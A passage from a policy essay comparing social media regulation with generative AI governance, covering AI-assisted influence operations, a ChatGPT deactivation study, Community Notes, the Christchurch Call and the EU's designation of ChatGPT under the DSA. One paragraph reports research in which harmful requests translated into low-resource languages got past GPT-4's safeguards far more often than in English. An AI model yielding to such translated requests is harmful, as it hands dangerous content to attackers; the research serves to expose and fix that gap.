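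Deliberate campaigns look more familiar. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two that the company disrupted in October 2026. The Russian one ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Local employees, who apparently didn't know who they worked for, produced most of the centre's published research, rather than ChatGPT. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings. The Bolivian government officially denied one recording's false claim that La Paz was about to lose its water supply. The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists.

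OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point impact scale, as Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. Earlier campaigns had rarely rated above 2. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. This similarity supports Appel's view that AI companies can use what platforms learned about such campaigns. It also means a developer sees only part of the operation. OpenAI could close the accounts but had no control over the research centre or the outlets that printed the articles.

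Companies also choose which campaigns to publicise. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes probably Chinese accounts that generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI has a large commercial interest in data centres. The report may be accurate, but outsiders would have more reason to trust such findings if independent researchers could check the evidence.

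### Computational social science

Appel's third recommendation is to do more computational social science research on generative AI. This field uses large digital datasets and computational methods to study how people behave, for instance by analyzing millions of posts or running an experiment with thousands of an app's users. She argues that every other recommendation needs this research, because without it nobody can tell whether a measure works. TikTok's time limit, for example, was a plausible measure that did almost nothing.

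Social media researchers developed the deactivation experiment, in which they pay people to give up a platform and compare them with people who keep using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants during that time.

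Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. This effect is small, and similar experiments have found effects of about the same size for Facebook. The 14-day group also met more people in person, but their general wellbeing, emotional state and time spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 participants answered the follow-up survey.

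The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so expectations may explain part of the result. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depend on it most. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the responses described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change.

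The finding matters for policy because 84.4% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not companionship. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people take small requests for help to AI instead of to friends and coworkers. If so, laws about companion chatbots don't cover the more common way AI may affect loneliness.

### Present harms and extreme risks

Appel also criticises some AI companies for focusing more on distant, extreme risks than on harms that are already happening. Social scientists can measure present harms, so companies can find out whether their remedies work. A company that concentrates on hypothetical catastrophes gets much less feedback, and may neglect users who need help now.

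The counterargument is that some harms are too severe to address only after they occur. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments and companies need to prepare in advance for catastrophic misuse and loss of control, because AI may develop faster than institutions can react. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, so it is hard to argue that the field as a whole was preoccupied with safety. The history of social media partly supports their case for preparing early. Carozza and Nossel, who know that history from Meta's Oversight Board, urge AI companies to anticipate risks and act early.

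The disagreement is partly about how much evidence a company needs before it acts. Experiments on users can't establish how likely a catastrophe is, but tests of models' capabilities provide some evidence before anyone is hurt. The two kinds of risk also overlap more than they did in 2024. For example, OpenAI gives US voting-system manufacturers special access to its models so that they can find weaknesses before attackers do. This helps protect elections and prepare for the cyberattacks that more capable models make possible.

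### Languages and local knowledge

In her fourth recommendation, Appel asks companies to take a more global perspective, with local experts and proper support for languages other than English. Her cautionary example is Myanmar, where the army began a campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in August 2017. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had spread on Facebook for years, and UN investigators called the company's response slow and ineffective. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

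Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough, and hired many more Burmese speakers. The hiring was necessary but insufficient. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements inciting violence against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved them all. Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them.

Community Notes would be a poor substitute in such a country. The Oversight Board advises Meta not to introduce notes where there is a crisis, prolonged conflict, a repressive government, organised disinformation or persistent obstacles to internet access. Myanmar meets most of these conditions. The algorithm also relies on a society dividing along a single line, as the US roughly does between left and right. Where ethnicity, religion and language divide people in different ways, members of a majority who disagree about politics could still agree on a false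 note about a minority.

Language models can write in far more languages than Facebook's reviewers could read, but their safeguards don't always work equally well in all of them. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and submitted them to GPT-4. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one translation, compared with less than 1% in English. A joint test by government AI institutes in 2025 covered ten languages and found a smaller gap, with safeguards often slightly weaker outside English.

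Election measures are also uneven. OpenAI provides the Democracy Works information in several languages, but only for the US, and live vote counts only for the US and Brazil. Elsewhere, ChatGPT relies on web search with links to sources, so voters in countries with few reliable news sites get the least help from it.

Appel offers the Christchurch Call as a model for international cooperation. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Two months later Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, persuaded governments and technology companies to join the Call, a set of voluntary commitments against terrorist content online. OpenAI and Anthropic joined in November 2023.

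Companies have become faster at stopping attack streams since Christchurch, where Facebook got its first user report 12 minutes after the stream ended. In 2022 Twitch stopped a gunman's stream from Buffalo, New York, within two minutes of the first shots, but a copy on a smaller site, Streamable, drew more than three million views. Generative AI makes this kind of cooperation harder, because fingerprints only find copies of material already identified, and a model can produce new propaganda each time. The Call also had an unusually easy subject, because almost every government wanted the Christchurch video gone. Governments agree much less about what a chatbot should tell people about politics.

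## Have other scholars and regulators drawn the same lessons?

Most other people who have studied the history of social media agree that it holds lessons for generative AI, but they disagree about who should act on those lessons. ICML gave Appel one of four talks in its July 2025 session on AI regulation and safety. Another talk in that session won the prize for an outstanding position paper. In it, Sanchaita Hazra and colleagues argued that AI safety research concentrates on harmful content and extreme risks and neglects people's jobs. Appel's place in the session shows that the organisers found the argument worth discussing, but it is weak evidence that the argument persuaded anyone.

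### What went wrong on social media

In *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, Napoli and Adi (2025) draw lessons from the failures of the period when Facebook's motto was "Move fast and break things". They argue that policymakers let the promise of innovation guide their decisions, that self-regulation had serious limits, and that social media needed a dedicated regulator. They think these lessons also apply to generative AI, where the stakes may be even higher.

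Appel takes more of her examples from companies' own measures, such as Meta's Oversight Board and Facebook's tools for explaining its feed. Companies can adopt such measures long before a legislature passes a law. But Napoli and Adi's account better explains why some of these measures did not last, such as Meta's fact-checking in the US and Twitter's free data access for researchers.

A dedicated regulator might not have solved the problem either. The European Commission enforces the DSA's binding rules against the largest services, but it is a political body that also negotiates trade with the United States. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) treats this as the main weakness in the EU's position, since American tariff threats could affect decisions about American companies. An independent agency would be better protected from that pressure but could still be slow, as researchers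 who applied to the Irish regulator for platform data have found.

Some people doubt that the main failure was too little regulation. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation Avoid Past Mistakes, Make Different Ones* (2025) attributes some criticism of social media to a "backlash against 'Big Tech'" and refers to the "alleged death of democracy". Someone who thinks the harms were exaggerated will conclude from the same twenty years that legislators should avoid overreacting. Appel's approach has an advantage here, because people who disagree about the overall record can still agree on whether a particular measure worked.

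*Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2024) is closer to Appel's comparison of the two media. Abiri sees generative AI as the next step after search engines and social media, and worries mainly about trust. Social media let people bypass the newspapers and other institutions that used to filter public information, and chatbots can go further by giving each user a personal version of the truth. He argues that risk-based laws suit measurable dangers, such as a biased hiring tool, but don't make the companies that inform the public trustworthy. He therefore wants regulation to change those companies' incentives, including through the rules that shield them from liability.

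Appel also treats public trust as a goal in her first recommendation, where she calls on companies to counter both bias and the perception of bias. Her survey with Pan and Roberts suggests this will be difficult, because a rule that earns one party's trust may lose the other's. Better incentives would make a company more honest about its rules, but wouldn't produce rules that both parties like.

### Ways to complain about a chatbot

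Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer made one of the earliest detailed proposals for applying social media law to chatbots, in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). They wanted to extend selected DSA rules to generative AI. One rule, "notice and action", lets anyone report illegal content and requires the company to deal with the report. Another gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with proven expertise in finding such content. Appel cites their work in the preprint, but many of her examples are voluntary measures, while they propose legal duties.

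Carozza and Nossel similarly want companies to let users object to an answer that is false, defamatory or harmful, get a reply, and reach a human in severe cases. They also want companies to make sure a chatbot doesn't regenerate material they have removed for good reason.

That last demand is much harder to meet than on social media, where a complaint identifies one post that the platform can delete. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely described him as the murderer of two of his children. With no post to delete, a developer can filter answers that mention a person's name, but this also blocks true answers, and the false association may remain in the model. The victim may also never learn of false answers that other people receive. A complaints procedure would still help those who do find out, and developers could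 use a large number of complaints to find where a model regularly goes wrong.

Carozza and Nossel also criticise how little AI companies publish about their content rules. In December 2025 they counted just over three pages in Meta AI's use policy, compared with roughly 80 pages of standards for Meta's social networks. OpenAI's guidelines had just over 1,000 words. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which also publishes the Model Spec, a much longer description of how its models should behave. As members of the Oversight Board, Carozza and Nossel have an interest in the reputation of outside oversight, and they give Meta credit for accepting it. But their proposal doesn't depend on a board, and a legislature could require every large chatbot company to have a complaints procedure.

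In the United States, Tech Policy Press' *To Move Forward with AI* proposes strengthening and clarifying social media bills on matters such as transparency, researcher access and children's safety so that they also cover generative AI. This would save legislators some drafting, but a bill that has never become law has no record of success or failure and can show only what people wanted from social media companies.

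### The same advice from tobacco and oil

Appel also helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which provides a check on the social media analogy because it draws instead on the histories of internet security, tobacco and energy. The report deals with the most capable general-purpose models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked for expert advice after he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024.

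The internet's early designers paid little attention to security, so later engineers had to add it to a system millions of people already relied on. Tobacco companies knew far more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public. Oil companies' own scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately while the industry cast doubt on it. The California group concluded from these cases that governments should act early and should not rely on a company's own account of its risks. It recommended more transparency, outside evaluation with legal protection for evaluators, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents.

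Much of this overlaps with Appel's advice on transparency and researcher access, so the case for those measures doesn't depend on the comparison with social media. It applies to any industry that knows more about its products than the public does and has reasons not to disclose it. That makes the recommendations more robust, though the agreement is weaker evidence because Appel contributed to both documents.

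Social media is most useful as a precedent where people disagree about what counts as harm. Everyone agrees that lung cancer is harmful, but many people defend posts that others want removed, and tobacco regulation doesn't show how to treat both sides of a political argument fairly. Community Notes, appeals boards and research on partisan attitudes to moderation all come from attempts to deal with such disagreement. Content moderation also has to work in dozens of languages, a problem cigarette makers didn't face. The older industries are probably better precedents for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

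The California report also quickly influenced legislation. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Developers will find these duties harder to drop than Meta found its fact-checking programme.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The EU has gone furthest in applying social media law to a chatbot. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this status (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The category had previously contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

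The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. The Commission published that number without endorsing OpenAI's calculation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the number covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function, so the total number of users is higher.

Size was therefore never the difficulty. The DSA defines a search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT can search the web, and "any format" can include a prose answer. Some websites block ChatGPT, but some also block Google. The EU's AI Act, a separate law passed in 2024, mentions chatbots that search the web and combine what they find into one answer.

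Whether ChatGPT is an "intermediary" is harder to settle. An intermediary transmits or stores information that other people provide, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. For this reason, Hacker, Engel and Mauer concluded in 2023 that generative models did not count as hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept that point about the answers but note that ChatGPT also stores users' prompts, and that paying users can make custom versions of ChatGPT and publish them for others. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that ChatGPT is a hosting service and that the custom versions also make it partly an online platform, the DSA's category for social media.

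Lorente and Gardhouse go too far when they suggest that ChatGPT might count as a search engine even when it doesn't search. They argue that a model stores knowledge from the web in its parameters and retrieves it in response to questions, much as a search engine uses an index. But an index leads to a page that somebody else wrote, and they acknowledge that nobody can trace a model's knowledge back to particular sources. An encyclopedia also answers questions on almost any subject without being a search engine.

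The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can, among other things, search the web to respond to users. The legal scholar Tobias Mast commented on the decision in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026) on 3 September, when the full decision was still unpublished. Mast considers the classification reasonable but expects some provisions to suit ChatGPT poorly, because legislators wrote the DSA for services that distribute other people's content. OpenAI did not contest the classification, so a court may not examine it soon.

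Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, warns that calling ChatGPT a platform might have implied that its answers were somebody else's content, because platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload. The risk was probably limited, since the DSA protects a host only for information that users provide, and a new label would not change who wrote the answers. But the risk helps explain why a regulator might prefer to adopt the duties of social media law without its main protection from liability.

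The designation only partly supports Appel's analogy. ChatGPT now has many of the same duties as Facebook, which is the kind of borrowing she recommends. But the Commission said it designated ChatGPT because it resembles Google in one respect, and did not cite the features ChatGPT shares with social media, such as personalisation.

### Which conversations the law covers

The DSA should now apply when someone asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election, but according to a Politico report that Stan relays, it may not apply when the same person then discusses whom to vote for. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so a narrow reading of the DSA that covers only web searches could exclude more than half of queries.

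Vermeulen and Lemoine think the law may reach further. The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. But they also compare the case to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages.

The broader reading fits the law's aims better. The risks that OpenAI must assess include harm to minors and to users' mental wellbeing, which are more likely to arise in a long personal conversation than in a search for opening hours. A narrow reading would also create a strange incentive, because unsourced answers from the model's memory would face less scrutiny than answers with links that users can check.

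### The new duties

OpenAI must assess these risks every year and before it introduces a function likely to affect them seriously. In *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), Slaughter and May expects this to be demanding for a product that changes as often as a chatbot. OpenAI must also reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit every year, give vetted researchers access to data, and report on its content moderation twice a year. Breaches can cost up to 6% of global annual turnover, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

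These duties did not yet apply in early December 2026. The Commission's notice, IP/26/1772, gives the company four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, gave the end of November, but that would be only three months.

Two of the social media rules can fit chatbots awkwardly. One DSA rule requires at least one recommendation system that doesn't use profiling (the use of personal data to predict what someone wants). On Instagram, this could be a chronological feed. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) suggests that OpenAI might comply by letting users turn off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. But a user may still reveal an illness or a political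 opinion within a single conversation, and the chatbot will use it in later answers. A chatbot that ignored everything except the latest message would be of little use, so the rule probably needs a different form for chatbots.

The advertising rule is more promising. OpenAI must publish a searchable record of its advertisements and how advertisers targeted them. ChatGPT advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations they want to appear in. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish these hints because they would show whether a company had asked to appear in conversations where people describe symptoms of a disease. She thinks OpenAI may object that the rule covers advertisements aimed at groups of people, not topics. The rule's wording partly supports this objection, but someone who describes symptoms to a chatbot has revealed as much as most advertising profiles contain.

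Compliance is expensive. Verfassungsblog cites estimates for a single large platform that range from $150 million, from the research centre of a technology trade association, to €260 million a year, from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Chatbot companies avoid the extra duties until they reach 45 million users, but the prospect of these costs could discourage some from growing in Europe.

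Enforcement is also slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026. A case against OpenAI on the same timetable would end around August 2028, and by then the company will probably have replaced its current models several times. The Commission could move faster with Grok because xAI had built the chatbot into X, which was already subject to the strictest rules. It opened an investigation into X in January 2026.

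OpenAI also has obligations under the AI Act, and Burges Salmon expects it will take considerable effort to work out where the two laws overlap or conflict. The EU has in effect taken both sides of the dispute Appel describes, since it wrote a new law for AI and then extended an existing one.

### The American alternative

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that dates from 1938. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. When it investigates a possible violation, it can also compel a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify.

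The FTC has already used this law against Facebook. It accused the company of breaking its privacy promises, obtained an order against it in 2012, and imposed a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating that order. Consumer protection law can therefore help enforce the voluntary measures Appel favours, because a company that advertises a safeguard and doesn't provide it may be deceiving its customers.

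But this works best against companies that have made clear promises. A company that says little about its safeguards is harder to accuse of deception, so the FTC would have to show that its conduct was unfair, which usually means proving substantial injury to consumers. Under the DSA, OpenAI has to assess the risks to minors regardless of what it has promised.
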